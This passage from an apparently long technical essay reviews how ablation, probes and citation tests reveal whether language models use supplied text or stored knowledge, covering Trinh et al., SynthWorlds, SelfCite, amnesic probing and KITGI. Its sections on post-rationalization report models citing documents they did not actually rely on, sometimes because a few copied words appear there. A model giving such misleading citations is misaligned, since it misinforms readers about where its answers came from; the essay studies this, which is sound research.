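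Trinh and colleagues treat the low score as a failure, but whether it is one depends on what the score is used to find out. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for a document search needs to know whether the text changed the answer, and zero is the right score if it didn't. But deleting the text can't show whether the answer depends on a fact the model also learned in training, because that fact is still stored in the weights.

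### Putting knowledge into the weights on purpose

Researchers rarely know what a model learned in training, since developers seldom publish the data. Trinh and colleagues addressed this by adding knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on one corpus of cybersecurity documents and held out a second corpus. Their 1,987 multiple-choice questions come from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For each question, they retrieved ten candidate passages from each corpus, had GPT-4o rate their relevance and kept the three most relevant from each corpus. GPT-4o then combined the six shuffled passages into one readable document.

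They scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, both before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. The models clearly learned to answer the questions, but may not have learned this from the documents. Trinh and colleagues at one point describe the questions and correct answers as coming from the training set, and 96.8% would be remarkably high for a model that had read only background material. A model that had memorised the answers wouldn't need the facts in any of the passages, whichever corpus they came from.

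### Four measures

Let *A* be the accuracy under four conditions: with no passages, with all six, with only the *k* highest-scoring passages ("top"), and with all except those ("rest"). The gain from context is *G* = *A*(all) − *A*(none). Then

utility = (*A*(top) − *A*(none)) / *G*,

removal impact = (*A*(all) − *A*(rest)) / *G*.

Utility measures how sufficient the top passages are, and removal impact measures how necessary they are. Trinh and colleagues compute both on the model before fine-tuning and combine them as √(utility × removal impact).

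Consistency compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap:

consistency = (1 − ρ) Σ ρ^(*d*−1) × overlap(*d*),

where overlap(*d*) is the share of the top *d* passages that the two rankings have in common. With ρ = 0.5, agreement about the very top passage carries half the weight. An overall score takes the harmonic mean of consistency and the combined score for the original model.

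Source separation tests whether the scores reveal which corpus a passage came from:

source separation = passages assigned to the right corpus / all passages.

The measure covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without passages and the original model gets wrong, and guessing gives 0.5. The four methods produce scores rather than source labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert the scores into labels. With AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as new to the model if it receives at least an equal share of the total positive score, and as already learned otherwise. With ContextCite and TracLLM, each positive score is divided by the highest one to get *s*, and the passage counts as new if *s* is above zero and at least *p*(1 − *s*), where *p* measures how well the model recovers the response with no passages.

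### What the scores revealed

The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Utility, top passage | Removal impact, top passage | Utility, top three | Removal impact, top three | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 57% | 7% | 78% | 19% | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 62% | 5% | 84% | 24% | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 56% | 7% | 78% | 24% | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 86% | 25% | 100% | 44% | 0.37 |

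Across the three models, consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would have an average consistency of about 0.32, so the lowest scores are barely above chance.

Fine-tuning on the passages' content may not be the only reason the rankings changed. ContextCite removes passages at random, so its ranking can vary between runs on the same model, and passages with similar content can easily swap places. Scoring the passages twice with one model would show how much of the change is noise. Fine-tuning on an unrelated corpus would show how much comes from fine-tuning in general.

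If a method correctly measures the effect of the text, its scores should also change somewhat, because a passage should matter less once the model has learned what it contains. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, because the method compares internal representations instead of measuring how probable the response is.

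Source separation stayed close to 0.5 throughout, and the best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley with Llama. However, this test may have been impossible to pass. It includes only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without any passages, so the model didn't need the passages from either corpus. The label also records only which corpus a passage came from, and the model may have learned the facts in an unseen passage elsewhere.

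The same methods can predict the effect of removing text very accurately. On TyDiQA, another question-answering dataset, ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score of 0.97 for Llama, out of a maximum of 1. Removal scores can evidently be accurate without indicating where else the model could have found a fact.

### Copies in the other passages

Removing the passage that ContextCite ranked highest reduced Qwen3-32B's gain from context by only 7%, although that passage alone recovered 57% of the gain. The other five passages probably contained much of the same information. Knowledge in the weights is a less likely explanation, because the figures come from the original model and both are measured relative to its gain over having no passages.

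On a scale where accuracy is 0 with no passages and 100 with all six, the top passage alone scores 57 and the other five together score 93. The interaction between them is 100 − 57 − 93 + 0 = −50, a clear sign of redundancy. Redundancy is expected here because Trinh and colleagues chose all six passages for their relevance to the same question.

The figures for Llama are less reliable. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, every utility and removal impact is a multiple of one eighth, after rounding. We would see this pattern if the passages had raised the number of correct answers by only eight. A single question would then change the result by 12.5 percentage points.

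Removing every passage distinguishes the two kinds of redundancy. If the answer stays the same without one passage but changes without all six, the other five were supplying the missing information. If it stays the same with no passages at all, it didn't depend on any of them.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Fine-tuning only roughly approximates how models usually acquire knowledge. In pretraining data, a common fact appears in many wordings and a rare one perhaps once, whereas Trinh and colleagues trained on a narrow corpus three times shortly before the test.

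In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled pretraining by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the larger models five retrieved passages per question, taken either from the text the model had trained on or from text it had never processed. Passages from the training text provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of passages from the unseen text.

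A fact's presence in the training data is therefore a poor reason to expect that removing it from the input will have no effect. Models of this size retain only part of their training data, and they do better with the text in the input. For an ablation, it is better to count a fact as known only if the model can produce it unaided, which researchers can test.

### Generating without supplied knowledge

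The simplest such test is the no-knowledge condition. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) used it to sort 1,000 questions by whether each model could answer them alone. Pandey then added either passages found by a search program or a passage guaranteed to contain the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B on the 756 questions whose answers were in the corpus.

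| Questions | No passages | Retrieved passages | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known without passages | 100 | 48.8 | 58.4 |
| Unknown without passages | 0 | 8.0 | 14.6 |

The model knew 18.5% of the answers, so the overall effect of the retrieved passages is

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 points.

Removing the passages would raise accuracy slightly. This average change combines a gain of 8 points on unknown questions with a loss of 51 points on known ones, so it helps to report the two groups separately.

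Both changes are probably exaggerated. The way Pandey formed the groups guaranteed the scores of 100 and 0, so regression to the mean would pull both towards the middle in any second run. A passage also counts as "containing the answer" if it just includes the right words. The corpus held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and many of its passages may mention the right name or date in connection with something else, which would help to explain why the model so rarely used them.

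A no-knowledge run tests whether the model can do the task, not whether it knows a particular fact. T5-Large may know that a bike has two wheels and still write a bad sentence with the words "bike", "music" and "ride". To test a single relation, a researcher could ask the model about it directly, in several wordings, and then compare the effect of removing relations the model knew with the effect of removing relations it didn't.

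### Invented, recent and false facts

Another remedy is to supply facts that can't be in the weights. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two collections with the same facts and structure, each containing over 6,000 documents. One uses real names, and the other consistently replaces them with invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They wrote 1,200 matching questions for each collection, and every question requires combining several facts.

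Without documents, the models scored about 20 on F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) when the names were real, and almost zero when they were invented. Given the relevant documents and some distractors, the models did about equally well with both sets of names, or slightly better with the invented ones. The documents therefore raised scores by roughly 20 points more when the names were invented. An ordinary ablation with real names would miss those 20 points, because the models can answer some of the questions from knowledge in their weights.

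The researcher should keep the supplied documents fixed in such a test. When Gu and colleagues let a search program choose the documents, it found fewer of the relevant ones in the invented world. A test run that way would measure the quality of the search along with the value of the facts.

Renaming is much harder to apply to ConceptNet. Gu and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge intact, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors, and most ConceptNet relations are of this kind. A researcher could call a bike a "dax" and supply the relation that a dax has two wheels. But raters would then have only the supplied relations to judge whether a sentence about a dax is plausible.

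Recent facts avoid this problem only until developers train new models on them. MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset from 2021, was designed so that its questions could not be answered without the accompanying text. Gu and colleagues point out that Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26 F1 without that text. Each model tested on a dataset like this therefore needs its own no-knowledge run.

A researcher can also supply a fact that contradicts what the model learned but, as with MisleadQA, this tests whether the model follows the text, not whether its answer depends on the true version. The wording also affects the result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, while crudely swapping names made the text implausible. The same paper cites tests on six models in which, in over 60% of cases, adding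 a passage, even an irrelevant one, made the models disregard an answer they had learned.

### Probes for the source of an answer

Instead of changing the input, a researcher can look for signs of the source inside the network. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as its input. The main version averages the activations over the layers, with learned weights, to get a vector *h* and calculates

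probability that the answer came from the weights = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are learned and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To make training examples, the researchers took named people, places and other entities from Wikipedia passages and used three prompts to test whether the model could recall each one. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to use its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to use the passage. At the first token of the answer, the probe distinguished the two cases with an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92, depending on the model. A more complex probe reached 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text scored up to 0.68, so the wording alone partly revealed which source the model had to use.

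When both the weights and the passage contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Removing the passage might not change these answers, since the model could produce them from its weights. The two results don't conflict if the probe identifies which copy of the answer the model used and removal tests whether it had another.

But the probe may partly detect whether the passage contains the answer, since in its training examples the answer appears in the passage exactly when the passage is the source. Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The main probe's score fell to 0.724, and the more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to chance. When the irrelevant passages didn't include the answer, the main probe correctly attributed 92% of answers to the weights. The main probe seems to detect more than the presence of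 the answer, but the 87.1% figure could still be too high.

Each model needs its own probe, and the method works best when the answer is a clearly marked name. A CommonGen sentence has no single word that expresses a fact such as "a bike is for riding", so this kind of probe would be hard to use on KITGI.

### Do supplied relations still help larger models?

Everyday knowledge is the kind a large model is most likely to have in its weights. In *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of giving Llama-2-7B facts from a knowledge graph. On CommonsenseQA, the model answered 39.1% of the questions correctly without the graph and between 42.1% and 51.5% with it. But Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with a seventh of the parameters, reached 52.9% without the graph, and GPT-4o reached 84.6%. Yuan and colleagues didn't give the graph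 to the stronger models, so we can't tell whether it would have helped them.

*KARMA-MV* (2026) compares how much a knowledge graph helps different models answer questions about cause and effect in music videos. The gain was 7.4 points for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2.6 for one with 9 billion and 0.8 for one with 31 billion. This fits the idea that larger models need less help, but the comparison covers only three models, all from different developers.

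The pattern also depends on how researchers measure the gain. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, retrieved text raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models, but raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests more for larger ones. Their largest model had only 3 billion parameters, so the accuracy trend may not continue in larger models. The format of the supplied facts can matter too. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a CommonsenseQA question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly when given the facts as sentences but had trouble answering when given them as triples.

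*Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) tested two much larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, the model first wrote a commonsense statement that might help, for example that people who have been shot don't usually grin. It then answered in a separate session with that statement in the input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two datasets, SNLI and the harder ANLI.

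| Model and dataset | No statement | Statement for every pair | Only statements rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SNLI | 69.5 | 65.9 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss, SNLI | 76.8 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Llama, ANLI | 63.3 | 63.8 | 67.1 |
| gpt-oss, ANLI | 68.6 | 66.8 | 73.5 |

Adding a statement to every pair helped in two cases and hurt in two. Using only the helpful statements raised accuracy by 3.9 to 8.5 points, but the model that rated the statements had been given the correct answer. The last column is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a working system could achieve. Also, only the prompt without a statement asked for an explanation, so the statement was not the only difference between the prompts.

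These statements came from the models' own weights, yet adding them to the input still changed many answers. With gpt-oss on SNLI, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 69.0% on contradictions and fell from 95.8% to 73.9% on neutral pairs, where the relation is neither entailment nor contradiction. Removing a fact from the input can therefore change the output even when the model already knows it, perhaps because stating the fact draws attention to it.

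None of these experiments removes ConceptNet relations from the input of a large model writing CommonGen sentences, and all of the models tested are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Relations such as "a bike has two wheels" probably add little on average now, while specialised or private facts probably remain useful because fewer of them are in the weights.

T5-Large, which Martínez-Murillo and colleagues used for KITGI, has only about 770 million parameters, so its large losses after filtering are weak evidence about what bigger models need. A strong model has surely learned that watching is a kind of looking, so deleting that relation should rarely stop it from using "watch" as a verb. The remaining relations about clocks could still cause errors, although a strong model would have more knowledge to help it recognise that they don't fit.

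Inferring from a current model to T5-Large would be just as risky. A current model might write equally good sentences with and without the relations even if the relations helped T5-Large.

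## What an ablation result explains and what it does not

If deleting a passage changes a model's answer, the passage influenced that answer, but it may contain nothing that supports what the answer says. A passage can also support every word of an answer that the model would have given without it.

### Causing an output and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways researchers use "attribution". **Corroborative attribution** identifies sources that support an output, for example because the output follows logically from them. **Contributive attribution** identifies sources that influenced the model when it produced the output.

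The formal definition of contributive attribution concerns training documents, and compares a model trained on a document with one trained without it. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. In one version of the definition, a document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original. Later researchers apply the term to text in the input, which they can delete without retraining the model.

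Whether a document supports an answer doesn't depend on which model gave it. If two models give the same answer, the same documents support both, but a document's influence on the answer has to be tested separately for each model.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the possible combinations with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another only praises Berlin's nightlife. The table adapts this example.

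| | Supports the answer "Berlin" | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the answer | The model took the answer from the document about the capital | The model misread the document about nightlife as naming the capital |
| Didn't cause it | The model knew the answer and cited the document about the capital because it agreed | The model knew the answer and cited the document about nightlife because it mentions Berlin |

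Deleting a document from the input helps show whether it affected the output, though this can miss a cause if the model also knows the fact. Reading the document shows whether its content is correct. T5-Large may have misread its input when it put a shirt on someone's head after being given a relation that placed a shirt on the upper body.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affects it, as in the top left cell. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite.

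An answer can be false even when its citation is faithful. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967 in a set of passages. The model then answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited those passages.

### Citations that follow a few copied words

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. They gave it five documents for each question in Natural Questions. They then copied a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long, from its answer, appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model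 had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he plays the Joker. When they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

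When they altered a previously uncited passage, the citation moved to it for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The control rate is zero because deleting the copied words restores the original input, where the model had not cited that passage.

The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The model cited these passages somewhere in the answer 79% to 90% of the time after the change, but this does not show a large effect, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected only passages that it cited before the change. When they counted only citations for the statement they had copied from, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

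These tests show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but they don't show that its answer came from memory. The model could have learned about Ledger from the right article and then chosen its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains words from the claim, so citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages.

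### Testing where the answer came from

Abbas and colleagues test the source of the answer more directly. They find a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. They count the answer as coming from the passages if the model gives the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original.

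By this measure, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) gave 1.2% of its answers from memory, the largest Qwen2.5 model tested (14 billion) gave 13.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B gave 15.7%. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation, even though the passages now gave a different number.

The rate depends on how the researchers change the number. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200. Rejecting an absurd date may be good judgement. An early version of the test also left the original number in passage titles, where the model could still read it. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

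A model can follow a false passage without having needed the true one, as in the MisleadQA tests. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it gave the false number in 191 of those cases once the passages were changed. Neither deleting nor changing the passages shows which source the model used when its memory and the passages agreed.

Abbas and colleagues also tried a program that checks whether a passage supports a statement. It was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, since a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result, because the changed passages contradicted the answers from memory. A careful reader could have told the two kinds of answer apart, but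 the program apparently missed the changed numbers.

### SelfCite: removal as a training signal

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None had clearly more faithful citations than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on RAGTruth.

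Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward the citation itself. Let *r* be a statement in the response, *C* the full set of supplied sentences and *E* the sentences cited for *r*. Two scores measure what happens when the cited sentences are missing and when they are the only ones left:

drop = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*),

hold = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*).

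The drop measures whether the cited sentences are necessary and the hold whether they are sufficient. In the sum, the terms for the full text cancel:

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*).

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.60 with the full text, 0.06 without the cited sentences and 0.54 with only those sentences. The drop is log 10 ≈ 2.3, the hold is log 0.9 ≈ −0.1, and the reward is about 2.2.

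Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to cite sentences. In their simpler method, the model writes a statement, proposes ten citations for it and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also used 2,000 documents with questions to train the model to prefer the chosen citations over its original ones.

The results are average citation F1 scores on five datasets. Citation F1 combines how fully the cited text supports each statement with how much of the cited text is relevant.

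| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on the chosen citations | 77.9 |
| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

Citing more text explains only part of the gain. On HotpotQA, always choosing the longest citation raised F1 from 64.1 to 65.1, while the full reward raised it to 68.8. Rewarding only the drop gave 66.6, and rewarding only the hold gave 67.0. Training could still have encouraged longer citations, so Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations to make the lengths equal. Without this step, F1 fell to 60.5.

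SelfCite therefore makes citations more supportive, at least as judged by GPT-4o, but it is less clear whether they become more faithful. The reward measures influence, so choosing the citation with the highest reward out of ten favours sentences whose removal changes the probability of the statement. The trained model probably learns some of this preference, but the benchmark measures only support.

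The reward also can't distinguish well between citations for a fact the model already knows. Abbas and colleagues tested whether drop and hold scores could distinguish between their six models' answers from memory and those based on the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the drop score averaged 0.59 and the hold score 0.67. Running their number-replacement test on a model before and after SelfCite training would show whether its citations had become better evidence of where its answers came from.

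### Whether a document was used, and how

Even a citation to the right document shows little about how the model used it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They ran the model on simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with either a document that gave the answer or an irrelevant one of the same form. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

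Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the document and the question. The question was identical in both runs, but swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or disrupt the citation. The activations where the model wrote the answer were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can add the citation and produce the answer through parallel processes.

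This would explain why a few copied words can change which document the model cites without changing its answer. However, the irrelevant documents seem to have differed from the relevant ones in both the name and the answer. A document stating that Uganda borders Kenya would better test whether a matching name is enough.

### Removing information inside the network

Another way to test whether a model uses some information is to erase it from the network's internal representations, wherever it came from.

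Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's final representation of the word. They then removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they tested how well BERT could still predict the word.

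As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages.

| Property | Classifier accuracy | Word prediction before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

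Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues then gave the part-of-speech labels back and retrained the output layer, and accuracy rose to 97.3%. This supports the claim that the lost information was mostly about parts of speech.

By contrast, removing information about where a phrase starts did not harm the model's output, even though a classifier could read that information from the representation with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common label. A network can therefore contain information that it doesn't use, at least from that layer onwards. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did almost as much damage.

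This method can only remove a property for which researchers have many labelled examples, and only in a form that a linear classifier can detect. It would be hard to apply to the single fact that a bike has two wheels, but it might work for the difference between nouns and verbs in T5-Large. If removing that difference made the model leave out "watch" even with all the relations supplied, this would suggest that the model needs to represent "watch" as a verb to use it.

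### Why input ablation can't identify the steps

*Causal Abstraction* gives a more general account of what such experiments can show. It represents a model's behaviour as two variables, an input that causes an output. Input ablation has the same limitation as LIME, which would give the same explanation for two networks that behave identically, even if they work completely differently inside.

One of the paper's examples is a task with four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One program could compare each pair and then compare the results. Another could look up the answer in a table of all 81 possible inputs. Changing the shapes would never distinguish the programs, because they always give the same answer.

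To test whether a network compares the pairs, a researcher has to intervene between the input and the output. In the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In a second input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and copies the activations thought to represent the first pair's comparison from the second run into the first run. If the network does compare the pairs this way, neither pair now counts as matching and the answer should change to "true".

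### From an effect to a claim about reasoning

A drop in accuracy shows that the model had reasoned with the missing knowledge only if several premises hold, each stronger than the one before.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | KITGI |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the relations lowered accuracy | New outputs in both conditions, rated blind | Accuracy fell, but on items selected for success |
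| The loss of their content caused the drop | Removing other relations does less damage | Not tested |
| The model used what they stated about the concepts | Changing what they state, with the same words, also lowers accuracy | Not tested |
| The model combined them with other information to work out a scene | The output changes as the combined facts imply, and internal tests find the intermediate step | Not tested |

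A relation's content includes its wording as well as the fact it states, so the content can affect the output even if the model ignores the fact. When Raman and colleagues swapped relation types in the graph, their models kept their accuracy on OpenBookQA, which is hard to reconcile with careful use of what the graph stated. A model can also use a fact without reasoning, for example by repeating it.

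Knowing which premise fails helps predict whether the relations will help on new tasks, and whether a simpler list of related words would work equally well. An engineer who only wants better sentences may not care, as long as the relations help.

### Priming, word sense and copying

At least three simpler explanations are compatible with a drop in accuracy or coverage.

A word can become more likely in the output just because it appears in the input. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this contextual entrainment. When Llama-3.1-8B completed "Greece is located in", putting "Bananas are yellow" before the prompt raised the score of "yellow", and putting even a random word like "Promotion" there raised that word's score. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes a similar effect in which true but irrelevant facts can make "Tokyo" more likely when the right answer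 is "Beijing".

In KITGI, deleting the relation between "watch" and "look" also deleted a mention of the required word "look". If every relation in the input repeated the concept, each deletion also removed a mention of it. Coverage could then fall because the input mentioned the required words less often, while "clock" and "wrist" were still in the input.

**Word sense.** The relation between "watch" and "look" may have helped only by indicating that "watch" was a verb. If so, a part-of-speech label might have worked just as well.

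**Copying.** The model may reuse a supplied phrase without working anything out. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the priming effect to whole sentences. Putting "Paris is part of France" in the input makes that sentence more likely as an answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?", although it is the wrong answer. When T5 described "a white shirt and black pants" from a retrieved sentence, copying was the obvious explanation. Removing the retrieved sentence would probably remove the clothes from the output, but this wouldn't show that the model had reasoned about them.

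### Tests that would separate them

For "watch", a researcher could start with the filtered KITGI input, which has only relations about timepieces, and add one relation at a time. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that "watch" will return to the sentence.

| Relation added | Word priming | Word sense | Use of the stated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| watch RelatedTo strap | yes | no | no |
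| watch RelatedTo observe | yes | yes | yes |
| watch Antonym look | yes | yes | probably not |

All three add one more mention of "watch". If only "observe" and "look" bring it back, priming by that mention isn't enough. If "look" works even when it is falsely labeled an antonym, the model is probably using the words as a hint about meaning and ignoring the relation type. One item would be weak evidence, so the researcher would need many ambiguous words and several relations of each kind.

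To test whether the model copies the retrieved sentence about clothes, a researcher could reword it to describe "a pale top and dark trousers". If the model copies, its output should change to the new wording. If the sentence helps because of the scene it describes, the output should stay equally plausible even when the model uses none of the sentence's phrases.

Showing that a model combines facts requires a task where the answer isn't stated anywhere. The earlier question about heights is one such task. If Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie, Alice is taller than Charlie. The model can't copy this answer, because no sentence compares Alice with Charlie. Reversing both comparisons reverses the answer but uses the same words, so simple priming can't explain why a model's answer changes correctly.

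A model could still succeed by choosing whichever of the two names comes before "is taller than". Adding different numbers of comparisons with other people would make that shortcut unreliable. If the model still answers correctly, its output depends on the combination of facts. To find out whether it works out the order of heights as an intermediate step, a researcher would have to locate where the network represents that order, copy in the representation from a run with the opposite order, and check whether the answer reverses.
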